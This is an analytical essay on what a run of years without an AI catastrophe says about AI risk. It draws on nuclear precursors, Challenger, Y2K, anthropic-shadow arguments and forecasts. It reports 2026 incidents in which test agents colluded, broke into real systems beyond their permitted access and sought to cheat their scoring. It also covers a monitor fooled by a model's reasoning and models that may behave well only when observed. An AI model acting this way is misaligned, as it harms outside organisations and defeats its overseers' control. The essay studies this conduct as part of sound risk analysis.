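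They estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981, after the NRC had ordered many changes to the plants, the estimate was 0.16, about 14 times lower. The yearly number of precursors had not fallen, with 58 in those two years and 169 in the previous eleven, although there were also more reactors by then. The events had become less dangerous, which Sattison attributes to more reliable systems, extra protection and fewer linked failures.

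The record since then supports the lower figure. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without severe core damage. The chance of that would have been about 1 in 10,000 at the older rate and about even at the newer one.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* ranks each event by its *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that core damage would have followed, given what had already gone wrong. The NRC calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. A simple count of near misses would give both the same weight.

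### The AI cases of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but both kinds of isolation failed. In an inquiry for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not improve their scores, because the company's scoring did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

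OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. One of its teams noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that after an alert on June 27, on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. On July 5 the company opened a security incident, made some repairs and resumed testing.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's AI-assisted monitoring with detecting the intrusion. Hugging Face cut off access on July 13, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. But many of the agents' runs had already ended on July 12, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine, so it is hard to know how much the defenders achieved. OpenAI's monitoring did not lead it to the activity until July 19, and by then agents had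 gained administrator access to part of its research systems.

Axios reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. Nothing published suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, and Anthropic later disclosed a fourth. The models' instructions ruled out internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it open. The outcomes differed:

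- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, and it did not stop when it recognised that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and then got into a security company's database. The public repository's automatic defences removed the software after about an hour.
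- An internal research model broke into outside systems and stopped when it concluded that they were real. When Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually carried on, so its restraint may have been luck.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after it had been unable to abort its task.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the tests, knew about these cases until Anthropic searched its old transcripts. The two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

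The near miss that could most easily have cost many lives involved an intelligence report, not hacking. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the report had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The false report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). American forces prepared to intercept the ship, and called off the operation only when officials discovered the mistake. Aircraft had already taken off, according to Hayes's *What Actually Matters About AI Right Now* (2026).

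No harm is publicly known to have resulted. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". But a boarding would not necessarily have led to one, and outsiders cannot tell how close the operation came to going ahead.

### How well did the barriers hold?

The Chinese ship case and the Minab school strike tested a similar barrier, which was people checking a false record before acting on it. Officials checked in time for the ship but not for the school, and it is much less clear that AI contributed to the error in the school strike. With one success and one failure, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that such a check fails, the same estimate it gives with no data.

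Anthropic has measured some barriers more directly, roughly as a power plant tests its generators. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the same model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also calculated that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

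The near misses also revealed barriers that can fail together. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken argument that everything around it was simulated. Multiplying the failure rates of the model and the monitor as if they were independent would therefore underestimate the risk. The 30% figure is also uncertain, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the copy.

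The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish which safeguards were active and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. With that information from enough incidents, analysts could start to estimate conditional probabilities like the NRC's.

### What near misses do to Ana and Ben

Near misses could settle Ana and Ben's disagreement quickly if they agreed about the barriers. Suppose both accept that one initiating event in 20 becomes a catastrophe. Ana's rate of 10% a year then implies two initiating events a year, or eight in four years. Ben's 0.1% implies one every 50 years. The evidence from four years without a catastrophe now depends on how many initiating events there were:

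| Initiating events in four years | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 2,750 to 1 for Ben |
| 1 | about 28 to 1 for Ben |
| 2 | about 3.6 to 1 for Ana |
| 3 | about 360 to 1 for Ana |

The absence of catastrophes favoured Ben's view by only 1.5 to 1. Four years with neither catastrophes nor near misses would have been far stronger evidence for it. Once near misses have occurred, though, which view the evidence favours can depend on whether we count one event or three.

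People disagree about which events to count. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, thinks it might be the last one we get. Hayes considers the break-ins failures of test set-ups and compares the agents to a robot vacuum cleaner that wanders into the hallway. She thinks the incident with the Chinese ship is far more relevant, because people believed a machine that was wrong.

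Ben can also reject the figure of one in 20. If he thinks only one such event in 2,000 would become a catastrophe, he expects as many near misses as Ana does, so they aren't evidence against his view. He can reasonably argue this about the break-ins, but it is harder to argue about the ship. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for clues about a test, so much more would have had to go wrong before they caused $1 billion in damage.

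### Nuclear false alarms

Estimates of the risk of nuclear war face the same difficulty. In 2008 Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, estimated the yearly risk of a nuclear war starting from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He counted three events in 50 years that could have set off such a crisis, one of which did, so he put the rate of crises at 2% a year. He then guessed that a crisis has a 10 to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that the first use has a 10 to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying the three numbers gives a yearly risk of between 0.02% and 0.5%, a 25-fold range that comes entirely from the two guesses.

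False alarms are much more common than crises, but they do not solve the problem. A 1980 US Senate report counted 147 false warnings of missile attack serious enough for a formal evaluation over 18 months. None led to a launch, which rules out a chance of launch above about 2% per alarm. At 98 alarms a year, that would still allow about two launches a year, which is too high a limit to be useful and the same one we would get just from knowing that 18 months had passed without a launch.

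Most of those alarms were easy to dismiss. In September 1983, however, a Soviet satellite system signalled that five American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. The barrier that held was largely one man's judgment in a tense year, so this event should not carry the same weight as an alarm that other sensors contradicted at once.

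### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

People can also mistake a near miss for proof of a safety margin. By January 1986, NASA's space shuttles had returned safely from all 24 of their flights. But on seven of the 23 flights whose booster rockets NASA had recovered, hot gas had damaged rubber seals, called O-rings, in the boosters. On the 25th flight, gas escaped past the O-rings in one of Challenger's boosters. The shuttle broke apart and seven astronauts died.

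The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. The 24 safe flights before the accident could not settle the disagreement, because a run that long had a 79% chance of happening at the higher risk and almost a 100% chance at the lower one. The loss of Challenger, however, was about 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68, by the time it retired the fleet.

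Managers could have learned more from the damaged seals than from the safe landings. On one flight, gas had eroded a seal to a depth of a third of its radius. Tests suggested that a seal would fail only at three times that depth, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design did not allow for any erosion. The damage was a sign that nobody understood how the seals behaved, so it could not be used as evidence of safety.

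The sociologist Diane Vaughan described the broader pattern, which she calls the *normalization of deviance*, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People find a problem that their design did not allow for, study it, and decide that the risk is acceptable. When nothing terrible follows, they start to treat the problem as normal and judge the next, slightly worse case against it. Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules and had not knowingly gambled with lives. The pattern recurred with insulating foam, which hit shuttles on many flights without disaster before a strike led to the loss of Columbia in 2003.

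OpenAI's decision on June 27 to let its evaluation continue resembles this pattern. Its decision to resume testing in July fits less well, because the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the agents' communication or understand its significance, so they could not have become used to it as a warning. Anthropic may be a better parallel. It had described milder versions of the same recklessness when it released earlier models, and it says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences could be.

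### Why a count of near misses can mislead

A list of near misses leaves out the occasions when nothing went wrong, and those can be essential to judging the risk. On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers who feared that cold would stiffen the seals discussed mainly the flights with seal damage, some of which had launched in warm weather and some in cold. The danger is obvious when the undamaged flights are included, because all four flights with seals colder than 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. The seals were far colder on the morning of the accident.

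Anthropic published a total to compare its incidents with. The first three involved six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. After a fourth incident added one more run, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which works out to about one in 69 million. The first figure is more useful because many of those transcripts were unrelated to hacking. But neither figure shows how often a model attacks real targets when it has internet access, because nobody has published the number of runs that had it. There is no total for military near misses, and the public knows about the Chinese ship only because four people talked to reporters.

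Several near misses may also share a cause. Hayes points out that break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google all arose in tests run by Irregular. Together, these incidents are closer to one data point than to several on how often test environments fail.

Another mistake is to assume a fixed ratio between minor and major accidents. In 1931 the American insurance official Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every serious injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Such a ratio can be useful only if the accidents have the same causes. BP's refinery in Texas City had been reducing its rate of everyday injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. Preventing slips and falls had done little to stop workers from overfilling a distillation tower. Similarly, break-ins during hacking tests are evidence about autonomous cyberattacks, but no ratio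 converts them into a risk of biological attack or war.

Finally, better detection can look like growing danger. Anthropic had disclosed no break-ins before July 2026 and four by September, but the earliest happened in January, and the company's first search missed it. Even the nuclear data have this weakness. The number of precursors above one in a million fell from 33 in 1987 to five in 1997, but Sattison warns against using the reports to judge whether overall risk rose or fell, because the NRC had repeatedly changed its selection rules and models. To compare years, analysts would have to search old and new records in the same way and date each event by when it happened, not when someone disclosed it.

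## Could the record be quiet for reasons other than low risk?

Anthropic's first search missed a break-in from January 2026, so a record can show fewer incidents than occurred. The record could also be quiet because safeguards stopped catastrophes, because harm has not surfaced yet, because AI systems behave well only while people watch, or because a large enough disaster would leave nobody to record it. Except in the discussion of human extinction, a catastrophe here means an event that meets California's threshold for the toll and its conditions on conduct.

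### Precautions and the Year 2000 bug

A quiet record measures the risk with current safeguards in place. After four quiet years, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate at about 0.75 catastrophes a year. If safeguards stop 95% of the events that would otherwise become catastrophes, the upper limit without them is 15 a year. The record therefore can't justify removing them. It also can't show that they work, because the record would be the same if there were no danger and the safeguards did nothing.

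The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, arose because many computer programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion finding and fixing the fault, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. People have argued for decades over whether the repairs prevented serious failures or the risk was low to begin with.

The economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of this money was wasted. If the repairs prevented a disaster, places that made few repairs should have suffered one. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, Eastern Europe did almost nothing, and many small American firms were unprepared. In September 1999, the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported that a US Senate panel feared breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy. All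 of these places had only minor trouble. Quiggin's later essay *Y2K* says that sceptics had predicted this during 1999.

Quiggin's other test uses timing. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultancy Gartner expected about 35% of failures to occur before the end of 1999. Nobody reported a critical system failing in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. That was reasonable, but by the rule of three, seeing no failures in the period when 35% were expected is still consistent with five or six afterwards.

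The software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, defends the repairs. Neither man is neutral, since Quiggin had dismissed the danger in newspaper columns and Thomas had led Deloitte's international Y2K business. Thomas points to faults that engineers found by setting clocks forward. At a Swedish nuclear plant, the computers did not recognise the date and shut down the reactor. At a Chrysler factory, the security system would not let anyone in or out. Other tests suggest that such faults were uncommon. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found date problems in about three.

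Thomas also explains that late starters did well because they received corrected software from suppliers and used cheap repair tools that others had paid to develop. Italy also paid for repairs. Estimates that Thomas quotes put its 1999 spending at $97 per telephone line, about half the American $195. Most companies had aimed to finish their repairs by December 1998, which weakens Quiggin's argument from timing too. Some failures also went unreported. The chairman of the Senate committee said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to discuss theirs, according to the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

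Quiggin replies that borrowed fixes could not have replaced the device-by-device checks that officials had called essential, and that if waiting cost so little, Australia should have waited too.

On this evidence, the repairs prevented many real failures, some of them dangerous, but the worldwide collapse people feared would probably not have happened even with far fewer repairs. Thomas concedes that systems depended on one another less than experts had thought. Quiggin's preferred policy of fixing faults as they appeared would probably have been enough for most systems, though it would have been a poor policy for the reactor.

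AI developers can run a similar test by switching off a model's safeguards in a sealed environment and seeing what it does, which is the equivalent of setting the clock forward. Models whose weights anyone can download are the closest equivalent of Italy, because users can remove their safeguards. If precautions explain the quiet record, harm should appear first among these models. If the risk is simply low, they should cause about as little harm as guarded models. The comparison is fair only for abilities that both kinds of model have.

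Developers could also publish how many serious attempts their safeguards block. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* compares two imaginary civilisations, one that detects and deflects asteroids and one that ignores them. The first learns how often asteroids come, while the second sees no sign of danger until an asteroid destroys it.

### Harm that has not surfaced yet

Y2K also caused a harm that nobody noticed at first. From January 2000, a computer system in nine British hospitals got women's dates of birth wrong when it processed screening tests for Down's syndrome. More than 150 pregnant women received incorrect results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. According to Martyn Thomas, the error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem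 published *Y2K Aftermath*, subtitled "Crisis Averted", on February 29, 2000. Most of the women with wrong results would still have been pregnant then.

A delay between cause and visible harm shortens the useful part of a record. If every catastrophe takes L years to become visible, then T quiet years are evidence only about causes in the first T − L years, and the rule of three gives a limit of 3/(T − L). For AI's four years:

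| Delay | Years the record covers | Highest yearly rate it allows | Share of AI use it covers, if use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.75 | 100% |
| 1 year | 3 | 1 | 47% |
| 2 years | 2 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 3 years | 1 | 3 | 7% |

A two-year delay reduces the likelihood ratio in favour of Ben's 0.1% over Ana's 10% from about 1.5 to 1.2. The ratio falls much further if risk grows with use, because the delay excludes the years with the most use.

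People notice an explosion or an epidemic within hours or weeks. A longer delay is more plausible for a security flaw in AI-written code that attackers discover years later, or for an intruder who gains access to a power grid and waits.

Analysts can test for delay by counting each harm in the year its cause occurred and checking whether the totals for past years keep rising. Insurers do this with claims that arrive long after an accident. If the total for 2023 stops rising while people are still searching for harms from that year, delay becomes a poor explanation for the low total.

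### Systems that behave well while watched

A capable AI system with harmful aims might behave well because it expects people to correct it or shut it down if it doesn't. Its record would then look just like that of a safe system.

This would require the system to recognise when people are testing it, which evidence from 2026 shows models can sometimes do. Anthropic's newer models recognised that they were being tested in the simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident.

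That is not evidence of a hidden plan, because a model trying to pass an inspection would behave better once it recognised the test, and these models did harm only after recognising it. Models can also misjudge their surroundings, as Mythos 5 did in the original incident, or notice a test without changing their behaviour.

A clean test record is still weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 1,000 of the tasks it does not recognise as tests, and never in those it does. If it recognises no tests, it has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 of them without a fault. If it recognises 90%, only about 300 tests can reveal misbehaviour, and its chance of a perfect record rises to 74%. The developer would then need 30,000 tests to learn as much as from 3,000 that the model could not recognise.

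Strategic behaviour cannot explain the whole quiet period, because the model behind ChatGPT in November 2022 was almost certainly too weak to keep up a deception across millions of conversations. If later models are behaving strategically, they should misbehave less when the signs of observation are clearer. Researchers can test this by giving a model pairs of tasks that differ only in those signs, or by checking samples of ordinary use without warning.

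These tests could expose a model that sometimes misjudges whether anyone is watching, but not one that behaves well everywhere until it is too powerful to stop. That danger, too, begins only above a threshold. Evidence about such a model would have to come from elsewhere, such as its training or its internal workings.

### Disasters that leave no observers

People can't find human extinction in their own history. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical records therefore understate the risk of events that can destroy all observers. In their example, a supervolcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one.

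Out of 1,000 planets like this, eruptions would strike 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or 9%, would have had an eruption. The true chance is 50%, which is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as the event becomes deadlier, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we cannot reliably use history to estimate the risk of an event that would certainly kill everyone.

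The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence of a low risk. To see how this works, compare the 1,000 dangerous planets with 1,000 safer ones, where the chance of an eruption is 10%:

| Type of planet | People, no past eruption | People, past eruption | No people left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (50% chance of eruption) | 500 | 50 | 450 |
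| Safer (10% chance of eruption) | 900 | 10 | 90 |

People who find no eruption in their past are on a safer planet in 900 cases and a dangerous one in 500, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. An astronomer on another world, who was never at risk, would get the same ratio by comparing the two planets' chances of no eruption, 90% and 50%, because the chance of surviving an eruption doesn't affect the ratio.

The shadow argument covers only planets with survivors. Among those, 99% of the safer planets and 91% of the dangerous ones have a quiet past, so a quiet past seems to favour safety by only about 1.1 to 1. But a safer planet is also about 1.65 times as likely to have survivors at all, and multiplying the two ratios gives 1.8 again.

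Teruji Thomas thinks the anthropic shadow seems convincing because it resembles fishing with a net that has six-inch holes, where catching only large fish is no evidence that the pond lacks small ones. But the size of the holes normally doesn't depend on the fish in the pond, whereas a species' survival depends directly on how dangerous its planet is.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a blog post by Toby Crisford, makes a similar case with Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. A player who plans to keep the same gun for a second round survives both rounds about half the time, while one who plans to switch survives both about once in 1,000. Keeping the gun is better because surviving the first round is evidence that you picked the safer one.

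Crisford finds that the shadow argument works if we also assume that there are a great many inhabited planets and that we should compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planets' histories. Somebody would then almost certainly be alive to ask the question however high the risk was, so our existence would not be evidence about the risk. Crisford considers that choice of comparison arbitrary. *A Pin and a Balloon* defends the shadow argument, claiming that the main objections fail and that Earth's climate may be more fragile than its long stability suggests. But anyone who has to act on the estimate will find the example of the two guns hard to answer.

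Observation selection hides extinctions but not narrow escapes, so if natural extinction events were common, we should find many near-extinctions in our past. According to a comment on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, scientists know of few, if any.

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used humanity's survival to put an upper bound on the risk of extinction from all natural causes combined. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would be 10%. They conclude that the true annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

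They then checked whether selection could have distorted this result. Humans may need a very long time to develop science, in which case any species able to study its past would find that it had already survived a long time. They modelled this development in four ways: as a single lucky step, a step that becomes likelier with time, a series of steps, and a fixed waiting period. With a single lucky step, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, even if science normally takes billions of years to appear, because when extinction is frequent, the few species that develop science in time must do so unusually fast. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years, those species would typically find a past of about 1,000 years, not 200,000.

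The bias becomes severe only if science could almost never have developed early, for example because it required a fixed wait of nearly 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because some African communities were making art and advanced tools up to 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. The limits also fit the lifespans of other human species and the extinction rates of mammals, which selection should affect much less. Teruji Thomas argues that no correction was needed, because humans' survival for long enough to become scientists is part of the evidence and should not be taken for granted. Including that evidence restores the original limits, even with a fixed waiting period.

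None of this puts an upper limit on the risk from AI, because humans were exposed to that risk for almost none of the 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their result does not cover dangers our ancestors never faced.

Selection hardly matters for smaller disasters. *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* extends the shadow argument to crises short of extinction, but a disaster that killed 500 people would kill only one person in 16 million. Even under the argument's own formula, if such a disaster had a 50% chance of happening, survivors would underestimate its probability by less than one part in ten million. For a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, the error would be about 6%. Selection therefore cannot explain why nobody has seen an AI catastrophe above California's threshold, since billions of people would be alive to report one.

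### Is the belief in danger unfalsifiable?

If precautions, delay and deception can all explain a quiet record, critics can fairly ask what would count against the belief in danger. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body created under the United Nations, declared that the Y2K repairs had averted serious disruption. Quiggin notes that the people in charge could always credit the repairs when nothing went wrong. They had little reason to doubt this, since they would have been blamed for a failure but not for overspending.

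Whether it is fair to defend a belief in AI danger by explaining away a quiet record depends on how likely the explanation seemed beforehand. Suppose an onlooker in 2022 thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is dangerous enough to make a catastrophe almost certain within four years, unless something hides or prevents it, and a 20% chance that something would. After four quiet years, the onlooker's probability of danger should fall from 50% to about 17%. To stay at 50%, the onlooker would have had to be certain from the start that something would hide or prevent any catastrophe.

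Someone who dismisses four quiet years as evidence about AI risk cannot also claim that a catastrophe in those years would have proved them right. Over any period, the chance of quiet and the chance of a catastrophe add up to 100%. If quiet is equally likely whether AI is dangerous or safe, then a catastrophe is too, and would not be evidence of danger.

Explanations that include a date or a place can be proved wrong. After the quiet start to January 2000, an article in Computer Weekly suggested that only 5% of Y2K problems had appeared and listed 16 risky dates still to come. Those dates passed with little trouble, and governments closed programmes they had planned to keep running for years. The hospital error shows that harm could be delayed, but the predicted wave of failures never came.

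The idea that an AI could behave perfectly until nobody can stop it is the most open to the charge of unfalsifiability, because no amount of good behaviour could count against it. Its supporters can answer by naming other evidence that would change their minds, such as results from a reliable method of reading a model's aims from its internal workings. Opponents who treat every quiet year as proof of safety and every near miss as proof that the barriers work also need to say what would change their minds.

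## Whose forecasts do the quiet years count against?

Quiet years count against a forecast only to the extent that it made a catastrophe by now likely. Suppose three people made forecasts in 2022 about events above California's threshold, including its conditions on conduct. Carla put the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2026 at 30%, and Dev put it at almost zero. Eve was the most worried and put the chance of a catastrophe at 90%, but she expected the danger to begin only in 2028.

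A quiet 2026 has a probability of 0.7 on Carla's view and nearly 1 on the other two. If the year does end quietly, an onlooker who started with equal confidence in all three views should now give Carla's 26% and the others 37% each. The quiet years don't help the onlooker choose between Eve, who is the most worried of the three, and Dev, who is the least.

Carla's loss is fairly small, since she would have had to forecast 90% to lose by a factor of ten. Whether the quiet years count against real pessimists depends on how many of them made forecasts like hers.

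### Forecasts from the month before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

According to a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute, the median AI expert gave a 0.35% chance that by 2030 AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the median superforecaster gave 0.01%. Even if all of that risk had fallen before the end of 2026, the quiet years would favour the superforecasters by only 1.003 to 1. The experts' median was 12% by 2100, so they placed nearly all of the danger after 2030. As with Eve, the quiet years so far count hardly at all against them.

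The tournament's questions about AI progress are a much better test, because the two groups gave clearly different answers and the results are in. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
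|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. That overstates the evidence, because the same general progress lay behind all four results, and someone who underestimated it once would probably do so every time. If we treat the four as a single surprise, the ratio is between 2 and 4. Even that is far stronger evidence than the four years without a catastrophe, which counted against the experts.

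However, it is evidence about AI progress rather than harm, so it does not show that the people who were right about the Olympiad are also right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions that had resolved, which covered subjects including climate technology and nuclear weapons. The institute also found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on those questions and their view of long-term risk.

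The institute also scored a rule that always predicts no change, and individual forecasters failed to beat it. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. A forecaster who always predicts no catastrophe will likewise score well until one happens.

### Two camps and a deadline of 2030

In 2023 the institute tried to find events that would settle the disagreement sooner. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a near-permanent collapse by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

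Each camp could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. They also disagreed less about the distant future than these figures suggest. The worried camp put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. But the worried camp expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, and the sceptics by about 2450, so a quiet 2026 hardly tests either date.

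One question was whether a "warning shot" from AI would occur by 2030. The worried camp's median forecast was 17% and the sceptics' was 3%. If none occurs, that will favour the sceptics by a factor of 0.97/0.83, or about 1.2. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated from the worried participants' other answers that their median risk estimate would be 22% without a warning shot and 32% after one. Even eight quiet years would therefore barely change their estimate, which is consistent with their own forecasts because they had mostly expected those years to be quiet.

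No single question did much better at narrowing the gap between the camps. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

### Warnings about GPT-2, GPT-4 and open models

Many public warnings had no deadline. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still cite this as a false alarm, and for GPT-2 itself it largely was. But OpenAI described what could happen without giving a probability, so its warning can't be scored as a forecast.

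Events have supported the general worry more than the specific one, since criminals now use stronger models for fraud. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Those totals do not show how much of the increase came from AI.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers carried on, and no clear catastrophe followed. This counts against anyone who thought that carrying on would probably lead to disaster within three years. The letter did not contain that forecast, and its signatories could have held Carla's view or Eve's.

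Warnings about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are similarly hard to score. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in 2023, two US senators wrote to the company about the danger of fraud, malware and harassment. No one has publicly traced an event above California's threshold to such a model. But the senators had not predicted one, and the harms they listed mostly occur as small, separate incidents.

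### Scenarios and surveys with dates

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is much more specific. In it, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, and in one of its two endings AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. For 2026 it describes rapid automation of coding and some lost jobs, but no catastrophe. It therefore correctly predicted that none would occur by December 2026.

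The title also doesn't mean that Kokotajlo was sure of 2027. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives Kokotajlo's later range for the arrival of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as 2027 to 2195, with a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one. If superintelligence has not arrived by the end of 2027, that rules out only about a tenth of the probability in a forecast like this.

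Kokotajlo's dates have also moved both ways. In 2025, he and a colleague, Eli Lifland, moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026). One milestone they track is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. Revising a forecast is reasonable, but a fair score has to use the probabilities published at each date, not just the latest ones or those that look worst in hindsight.

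One recent survey does resemble Carla's forecast. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the panel judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If that danger were spread evenly over the five years, a single quiet year would reduce the forecast's weight by about a third. If the 18 catastrophes would all occur together or not at all, the chance of any catastrophe would be only 10%, and a quiet year would reduce the forecast's weight by about 2%.

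People will find it hard to agree on whether those years were quiet. The panel's definition covers more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, but it also covers civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, and people already disagree about whether such damage has happened.

### Should the pessimists be embarrassed?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than people could design a still cleverer one, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, the management scholar El Louadi (2025) writes that sixty years later nobody has observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or misbehaviour too deep to correct. He argues that this absence "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about catastrophe in the near term.

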